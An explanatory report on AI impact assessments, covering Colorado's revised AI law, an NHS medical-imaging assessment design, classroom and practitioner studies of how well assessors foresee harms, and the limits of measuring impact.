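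Some documentation requirements remain. Developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known limitations and types of training data, and deployers must keep records. An employer could therefore learn from a vendor that a hiring tool is unreliable for people with career gaps, if the vendor has checked for this.

### The dispute over cost, vagueness and innovation

The argument over compliance costs continued after Colorado repealed the assessment duty. On October 26, 2026, the state's attorney general held a hearing on draft rules for the new law. Technology, banking and other business groups complained about the short time to comply and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

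*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) set out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation. It argued that the final rules would appear shortly before companies had to follow them, and that the state had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. The attorney general's office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that the office hadn't defined these and that the promise would not bind it later. The Chamber wanted companies to have at least twelve months after the final rules were published, a grace period, or staged deadlines.

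The complaint about missing figures is fair, and it applies to assessments as well as to explanations and reviews. The state would need to know how often assessments find something that companies then fix, as well as what they cost. Suppose an employer spends $30,000 assessing its hiring tool, and this prevents the 60 extra mistakes about returning carers. That is $500 per mistake, and someone who loses a job offer probably loses far more. But the same $30,000 would be wasted on a tool that didn't have this problem.

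The new law is also vague, as the old one was. Under SB 24-205, a company had to judge what counted as reasonable care, a foreseeable risk and a substantial factor in a decision. Under SB 26-189, it must judge whether software "materially influences" a decision. The attorney general's office proposed both a low and a high threshold for material influence in August, and Crenshaw was still asking it to narrow the rule in October. The new standard is broader than the federal one because it can cover scoring, ranking or recommending people. A private employer in Denver might have to explain a rejection that involved the same kind of tool a federal agency could use without an impact assessment.

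The innovation argument is that legal duties discourage companies from offering useful systems, especially small companies that can't afford lawyers. If such a law led a clinic to give up software that finds cancers earlier, it would harm the patients it was meant to protect. The exemption for smaller deployers partly addressed this worry, but a firm with 60 employees would still have had to do the full assessment. SB 24-205 never took effect, so there is no record of companies withdrawing useful systems or repairing discriminatory ones because of it.

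On the day of the hearing, EPIC (the Electronic Privacy Information Center), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed comments calling for stronger rules, and a lawyer from EPIC testified. Now that the assessments are no longer required, people's protection depends much more on how the rules define an adequate explanation and a meaningful review.

### Foreseeing harm or remedying it

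Rights that people can use after a decision work best against mistakes that only the affected person can recognise. Suppose a landlord's screening software rejects an applicant because it has confused her with someone of the same name who was evicted. An impact assessment might find that the software mismatches 1 per cent of applicants, but it couldn't identify her. An explanation would show her the eviction wrongly attributed to her, and she could have the record corrected. The same rights can help with harms that no assessor anticipated.

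However, the landlord has 30 days to explain the rejection, and another tenant may have moved in by then. Correcting the record would then help only with her next application.

These rights also help only the people who use them. Suppose the hiring tool wrongly rejects 80 of the 100 returning carers it misjudges each year. If one in ten of those 80 asks for a review and the reviewer corrects half of those decisions, four people get another chance and 76 do not. Those who don't ask may lack time or confidence, or may assume that the computer was right. The tool will treat next year's applicants the same way.

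Even a carer who complains sees only her own rejection. An explanation that mentions her career gap may seem harsh but reasonable to her, because she can't see that the tool misjudges one in five returning carers. The employer has the data to discover this before it rejects anyone.

If a company ignores her request, SB 26-189 gives her no right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 a company normally has 60 days to fix a violation, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. She could still bring a claim under the state's discrimination laws, but she would have to show that the tool discriminated against a protected group. SB 24-205 wouldn't have let her sue either, but the attorney general could have asked for the employer's assessment without waiting for her to complain.

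That assessment might not have helped her. Carers were not among the groups the old law listed, so the employer could have overlooked them unless it noticed that most were women. The federal experience also suggests that many companies would have finished their assessments late or left out important information. Colorado's repeal gave up a chance of early warning, but how good that chance was depends on how seriously companies would have looked for problems.

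Employers can still use complaints to find wider problems, but only after the tool has rejected some qualified applicants. For example, if reviewers overturn half of the rejections challenged by carers returning to work, but only one in twenty of those challenged by other applicants, the employer has good reason to test the tool on everyone with a career gap.

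## Whether assessors can foresee who will be harmed: a health service design and a classroom experiment

An employer that took Colorado's repealed duty seriously could still have overlooked returning carers if nobody filling in the form had thought of them. Impact assessments depend on people being able to work out, before a system is running, who it will harm if it goes wrong. There is little evidence about how well people do this. Researchers have mostly designed better ways to ask who might be harmed, and a few have watched people try to answer.

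### Seven steps to a set of medical images

In 2022 England's National Health Service (NHS) was considering a National Medical Imaging Platform, a large collection of chest X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans that companies and researchers could use to train and test AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, proposed in *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) that developers complete an assessment before getting access to the images.

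Suppose a company wants chest scans to train software that finds early lung cancer. It would go through seven steps:

1. The company's team spends two or three hours working through a questionnaire, and another hour or two writing up the answers. It describes the best and worst outcomes, who could be harmed and how to prevent that.
2. A data access committee turns away applicants whose answers are incomplete, full of jargon or reveal an unacceptable danger to patients or staff.
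3. Patients and members of the public discuss the answers at a workshop and look for harms the team missed.
4. The team revises its answers.
5. The committee decides whether the company can have the images.
6. The NHS publishes the assessment.
7. The team updates the assessment as the software changes. The committee can make continued access depend on this.

The fifth step gives the assessment much of its force, because the committee could refuse a company the data it needs to build its product. A European city only has to notify a regulator of what its fundamental rights impact assessment found. The committee's refusal would also come early, when the company might still be willing to change its plans.

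The questionnaire has no risk score. Britain's medical device regulator already sorts products by risk, but the Ada Lovelace Institute thought that system concentrated on harm to an individual patient when a device fails. The Institute wanted developers to consider effects on society too, and to ask "higher risk for who?" Developers judge how important and urgent each harm is, and how hard it would be to notice and to put right. Noticing harm is important for cancer software because a scan with a missed tumour looks healthy until the patient comes back ill.

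### The workshop with patients and the public

Developers may know a lot about scans but little about the lives of the people scanned. The institute therefore recommended a paid panel of 25 to 30 people, mainly from groups that are usually underrepresented. Eight to twelve of them would attend each workshop, where the company would present its software and the panel members would discuss whether the company's best and worst cases were realistic and what it had left out. Two independent experts would attend to help them.

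The lung cancer team might give a missed tumour as its worst case. A panellist from a migrant support group could add that the software might mistake old tuberculosis scars for tumours, and that some patients who received an alarming letter in a language they couldn't read would not come back for a second scan. A radiologist would probably have predicted the confusion over scars but might not have thought of the patients who wouldn't return.

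With so few people in the workshop, it matters a lot who the organisers invite. If they picked ten patients at random, a group that makes up 5 per cent of all patients would be unrepresented about 60 per cent of the time. Selecting for age, gender, region, ethnicity and income, as the institute suggested, makes such gaps less likely. But organisers can only seek out groups they already suspect the software will affect, so a group that was missing from the questionnaire because nobody thought of it may be missing from the workshop too.

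In an earlier version of the design, each applicant was to run its own workshop. Developers told the institute that they had trouble recruiting patients, and one asked, "Why would they want to talk to us?" A company might also play down what the panel said. The institute concluded that the organiser should be independent of the applicants and of the NHS, but then gave the job to the NHS's own AI Lab. The Lab existed to speed up the safe adoption of AI in health care, so it had its own reason to want applicants to succeed.

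Other parts of the design make it harder to ignore the panel. An official would write an account of the workshop, and the panellists would check it. The committee would compare that account with the company's revised answers, and could refuse access if the two differed significantly. The committee would have at least eleven members, including at least two who represent patients. One of the questions in its guidelines is whether a patient affected by the software would agree that the company's plans for reducing harm were reasonable.

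The panel has no vote. The institute admitted that a good discussion might not change the software, and described a better arrangement in which patients would share in design decisions. The patients would also meet again before the software went into use, to judge whether it should be used, and once more afterwards to report any harm.

The NHS AI Lab was unsure how the process would cope with a large number of applications, and suggested prioritising some of them for a workshop. The institute was concerned that somebody would have to guess which applications were riskiest before the panel had looked at them, and would probably focus on the harms that officials already understood. It recommended a workshop for every applicant at first, until the committee had enough past cases to judge by.

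### Whether anyone used it

The image platform did not exist when the Ada Lovelace Institute published its design for the assessment process, and the institute stressed that the process still needed testing. Its *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022) was also a sample version, which the institute expected to revise after trials.

Slides from the NHS AI Lab on the news site UKAuthority give spring 2022 as the start of a trial. NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI*, last edited in February 2026, still describes the assessment as "being trialled" with national collections such as the Covid-19 chest image database, but also says that the programme is complete. It reports no results. It would be useful to know how many developers took part, which harms the panels found that developers had missed, and whether the committee turned anyone away.

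Digital Health's *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m* reported a large cut in the Lab's funding. The University of Edinburgh's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab* announced a review of the Lab's work as a whole. The evaluators read 1,021 documents and carried out 85 interviews, according to NHS Arden & GEM's *Independently evaluating the impact of the NHS AI Lab*. Computer Weekly reported their finding that the pandemic, changes of leadership, spending reviews and government restructuring had slowed the Lab down. Any of these could have disrupted the trial, though the evaluators were explaining the Lab's progress in general.

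The design is therefore a well-argued proposal for finding harms that developers miss, without public figures on whether it finds them.

### Thirty-eight students and two imaginary chatbots

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) reports an experiment in which students filled in impact assessment forms. It took place in March 2023 during an 80-minute online class at an American university. The 38 students were taking an elective course on the social and ethical effects of AI, and all had some knowledge of machine learning.

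The students worked in teams of three or four at an imaginary company developing a chatbot that appeared on video as a realistic person. In each team, one student played a machine learning scientist, another a product manager, and one or two represented users or job applicants. Half of the teams assessed a general-purpose version that could take on any character and talk about anything, and the others assessed a version for first-round job interviews.

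Each team used one of three real forms: Canada's scored questionnaire, a similar online form from the US government's CIO Council, or Microsoft's template, which is mostly open questions and tables. Before and after the exercise, each student, working alone, named the three issues they thought the developers should deal with first, chose the most urgent of seven values, such as fairness or safety, and rated their concern about generative AI from one to five.

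| Form | Students | New concerns after using the form | Weaknesses that students noticed | Average concern, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIO Council** | 12 | Effects on children | Unfamiliar legal terms, too little information about the product | 4.08 to 4.50 |
| **Canada** | 12 | Economic effects of automation, records for tracing failures | Nothing on accessibility or on which groups would suffer most | 4.08 to 4.17 |
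| **Microsoft** | 14 | Stereotyping, job losses | Little beyond privacy and discrimination, vague advice on mitigation | 3.86 to 4.29 |

Even before they saw a form, students listed many familiar problems, including inaccuracy, bias, loss of privacy and a lack of transparency. Those with the interview chatbot also thought candidates might cheat by repeating the right keywords. Those with the general-purpose chatbot worried about deepfakes and about users trusting false information.

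The forms then drew the students' attention to particular harms. Afterwards, only five students named stereotyping as a top concern, and all five had used Microsoft's template, which asks about it. Several who had used the CIO Council's form, the only one of the three with a question about under-18s, worried about children talking to the general-purpose chatbot.

So a single question can make assessors think of people they would otherwise have overlooked. The same result suggests they may still overlook people the form doesn't mention. One student who had used the Canadian form complained that no question had made the team consider accessibility, or which groups the system could disproportionately harm. The form now includes questions about accessibility.

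Students also raised harms that none of them had listed beforehand, such as job losses among people who would never use the chatbot. More of them suggested practical measures, including a way to check whether a recording was genuine. The Canadian form includes questions about economic effects, so its wording may explain some of this too.

Half of the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent. That shows the exercise affected their thinking, but because the products were imaginary, no one could tell whether the students had moved towards the right answer.

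### Trouble with general-purpose systems

Students assessing the general-purpose chatbot found that parts of the forms did not fit it. The Canadian questionnaire, for example, has questions about the decision a system will help to make, but they had no particular decision to describe. One student remarked that the possible problems would depend on which industry used the chatbot. Another wanted to select several answers about the role of humans, but the form allowed only one.

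These students' average concern rose by 0.47 points, compared with 0.16 for those with the interview chatbot. They saw that more might go wrong but found it harder to record on the form. Johnson and Heidari concluded that general-purpose AI may need its own kind of assessment, and that the existing forms work only if assessors first choose a specific use. An assessment by the organisation that builds a chatbot can't replace one by the school or clinic that decides how to use it.

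### What the class could not show

Only 12 students used the Canadian form, so that group's 0.08-point increase in concern amounts to one student moving up by one point. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and described the figures as only suggestive.

No group discussed the chatbot for an hour without a form, so some of the increase in concern might have come from talking to classmates. Talking can't easily explain why only the Microsoft group brought up stereotyping, so this difference is stronger evidence that the forms had an effect than the changes in the averages are.

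Students also differ from the people who do this work. They had one paragraph of information about the product, no experience of recruitment and no manager waiting for them to finish. A real team would know more but might also have reasons to find fewer problems. Nobody in the class took part as an affected person, so a student playing a job applicant had to imagine that applicant's difficulties, just as a developer does.

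A direct test of foresight would need to follow a real system over time. Suppose a team lists 20 possible harms before launch, and complaints and testing over the next two years reveal 12 harms, six of which were on the list. The team foresaw half of the harms that were found. The other 14 harms on its list did not appear, but the team may have prevented some of them because it had listed them. Researchers would have to check which mitigations the team had put in place before calling any of the 14 false alarms.

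### A template made with the people who would use it

Another way to improve a form is to design it with its users. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024) describes how researchers and two compliance experts first sorted passages from the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 into topics. Fourteen AI practitioners and six compliance experts at a large technology company then commented on successive drafts in individual half-hour sessions. The final template covers the system's use and components, risks, mitigations, benefits and governance. The researchers wanted to emphasise benefits and risks equally because they thought existing templates concentrated on risks.

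The designers' choice of categories shows how difficult it can be to say who will be harmed. Laws and standards usually refer to effects on individuals, groups and society. The practitioners struggled to think of realistic risks for each of these, so the designers used three layers proposed by Weidinger and colleagues: the technology, people's interaction with it, and its wider effects on society. This makes the form easier to complete, but a team could fill in all three parts without comparing the effects on different groups, even though the problem is often a difference between groups.

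To evaluate the template, the researchers used it to write a report on an app that monitors employees' behaviour in company meetings in order to improve the meetings. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts read this report and a simpler one about the same app, then rated both on 12 statements. The template-based report averaged 3.87 out of five for completeness and 4.10 for breadth, scoring higher than the simpler report on both. Readers found both reports easy to use.

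This evidence is weaker than it looks. The simpler report did not list any benefits, so it was bound to do badly when readers judged whether its benefits were realistic. The paper also describes the 13 readers as new to the project, but the published details of the eight practitioners among them closely match those of eight people who had helped to design the template, with the same roles and fields and ages no more than a year apart. Two of the compliance experts also resemble earlier participants. If they were the same people, some readers were judging a template they had helped to design. Either way, the readers judged whether the report looked complete and realistic, and nobody compared its predictions with what happened to employees who used the app.

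One compliance expert mentioned a national system that estimated different groups' chances of finding work. It became unusable during the Covid-19 pandemic, and its documented limitations had not included such a risk. A better template would probably not have helped, because the labour market changed in a way few assessors would have predicted. The expert advised repeating the assessment whenever circumstances change, even if the software stays the same.

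### Drafting assessments with language models

Six of the template's readers wanted software to help fill it in. By 2024, researchers had built tools that use a language model to list whom an AI system might affect, how it might be misused, and its risks and benefits. The template's designers had proposed a system that collects information from staff, has a model add risks and mitigations, and passes the draft to experts for review. Today's models are far more capable, so the quality of those early drafts is a poor guide to what models can produce now.

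A model could help most by suggesting harms that a team might miss. A student in the classroom study pointed out that a completed form "depends heavily on the reliability and creativity" of whoever fills it in. A tired team might think of six harms from lung cancer software, and a model could add 50 more in seconds, perhaps including the unreadable letter. But the model would not have figures on how many patients at a particular hospital miss their follow-up scans unless someone supplied them. The team would still have to find out which of the 56 harms were likely at that hospital.

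If a model makes assessments easier to draft, it may also be harder to tell whether anyone has thought about the system. Readers could see the lack of thought in the Canadian employment department's assessment because it repeated one paragraph in six answers. A model could write six different, plausible paragraphs without any more evidence.

Researchers could test whether models improve foresight by giving some teams a model and others only the form, then comparing the harms each team predicts with those that later emerge. The system being assessed would have to be new, since a model's training data may describe the failures of an old one. Researchers could also vary when teams consult the model. Teams that see its list first might stop looking for harms themselves, whereas teams that begin alone could use it to find gaps.

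### How professionals do the work now

*The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) describes ordinary practice, based on interviews with 26 lawyers, consultants, data protection officers and other professionals in 17 countries between February and April 2025. Most of its evidence concerns assessments of how organisations use personal data. These are older and better established than AI impact assessments, so any problems that persist in them are likely to affect AI impact assessments too.

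Of the 21 professionals who discussed consulting affected people, 11 said this happened rarely or never, and five said they did it. Some of the five used surveys, questionnaires or focus groups, and one had asked people for their views on health care products. Other professionals gave reasons for not consulting, including confidentiality, expense and clients who saw no point in it. Six counted consulting the employee council as consulting affected people. This may work well for software that monitors staff, but a bank can't learn much about its customers that way.

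The law often allows assessors to skip consultation. In Canada's questionnaire, a department that does so loses only a few points, and the EU AI Act suggests involving affected people but does not require it. The Ada Lovelace Institute would have made the workshop compulsory and had someone other than the developer pay for it, which would remove at least two of the reasons the professionals gave.

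Instead, assessors rely largely on what they already know. Of the 22 who explained how they identify risks, half mentioned brainstorming, discussion or professional experience, and seven looked for specific harms to the people whose data the organisation used. One said that a single person is usually responsible for data protection, and another described assessments that one employee completes with little help. That person may be excellent, but has no colleagues involved who might point out a problem like the unreadable letter.

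Several professionals also complained that assessments concentrate on risks to the organisation. EU law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) to examine risks to people, and many interviewees understood this. Some organisations still treated the assessment as a way to avoid fines. Despite the legal duty to assess impact, they kept the same focus on risks to the organisation that software developers had when they assessed risk decades ago.

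Of the 26 professionals, 12 had no explicit criteria for judging whether an assessment was good enough. Others looked for completeness, clear reasoning or sensible mitigations. One pointed out that it is very hard to know whether the answers are accurate without testing them. A reviewer can see three paragraphs on affected people without being able to tell that the most important group is missing.

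Some professionals also said that organisations treated assessments as an afterthought, when the design was already hard to change. Several said that nobody reviewed the assessments after completion, and one said that organisations set the finished document aside and eventually forget about it. A review might have revealed harms that the assessor had failed to foresee.

Weighing benefits against harms was no more systematic. Only nine of the 25 who discussed trade-offs said they assessed them, and seven thought the company should decide how. One observed that privacy harms and benefits fall on different people and can't be compared. Mantelero gives a similar reason for rating each right separately.

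Wairimu and colleagues also asked about fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs). Five people had carried one out before the duty to do so began. Several liked the idea of building FRIAs on DPIAs to save time, but one warned of "assessment fatigue". Another noted that a deployer may identify a danger in a powerful provider's system and be unable to fix it.

Fifteen of the 26 participants did describe benefits for the people whose data organisations use, such as finding a problem early enough to prevent it. But the researchers relied on what experienced people think happens and did not check the assessments themselves. They also recruited through their own professional contacts, who may well work at more careful organisations than most.

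### When the measured impact hides the harm

Even assessors who think of the right people can choose measures that miss how those people are harmed. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue that an impact is a stand-in for the harm in someone's life, in a form that an organisation can define, record and act on. Each field of impact assessment has had to decide which effects to count, and Metcalf and colleagues warn that AI companies may choose measures that suit their own way of working but are far removed from what people experience.

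For example, suppose the NHS sets a fairness threshold for the lung cancer software: the share of cancers it misses can differ by no more than two percentage points between city and rural patients. Among 1,000 patients with cancer in each group, the software misses 100 in the city and 110 in the countryside. The difference is one percentage point, so the software passes.

But city hospitals scan these patients again after three months, while rural patients wait a year. The missed cancers therefore cause 300 months of delay in the city and 1,320 in the countryside. Although the measured impact is nearly equal, the harm is more than four times as great for the rural patients. The threshold can't detect this difference because it arises after the software has run.

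The company could even improve its result by doing more harm. If it adjusted the software to miss 110 cancers in the city as well, the gap in the assessment would fall to zero, but ten more people would have an undetected cancer and no rural patient would be better off.

Defenders of measurement reply, with good reason, that not measuring is often worse. Nobody can put a whole experience of illness on a form, but without a number a company can call a harm "minor" and say no more. An outsider can at least check a threshold, and an imperfect measure may expose a difference that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

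Assessors can also choose measures closer to the harm. The NHS could limit months of delay as well as missed cancers, and forbid the company from closing a gap by making results worse for anyone. This would weaken the objection by dealing with both problems in the example. It wouldn't fully answer it, because the measures would still leave out things like the fear of a wrong diagnosis. It would also cost more, since the company would have to follow patients after their scans.

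A third reply is to accept much of what Metcalf and colleagues say and let affected people help choose what is measured. A rural patient on the institute's panel might never mention error rates but could well ask how long people wait when the software makes a mistake. The data access committee could then require the company to report that waiting time before it receives the images, and again after hospitals start using the software.
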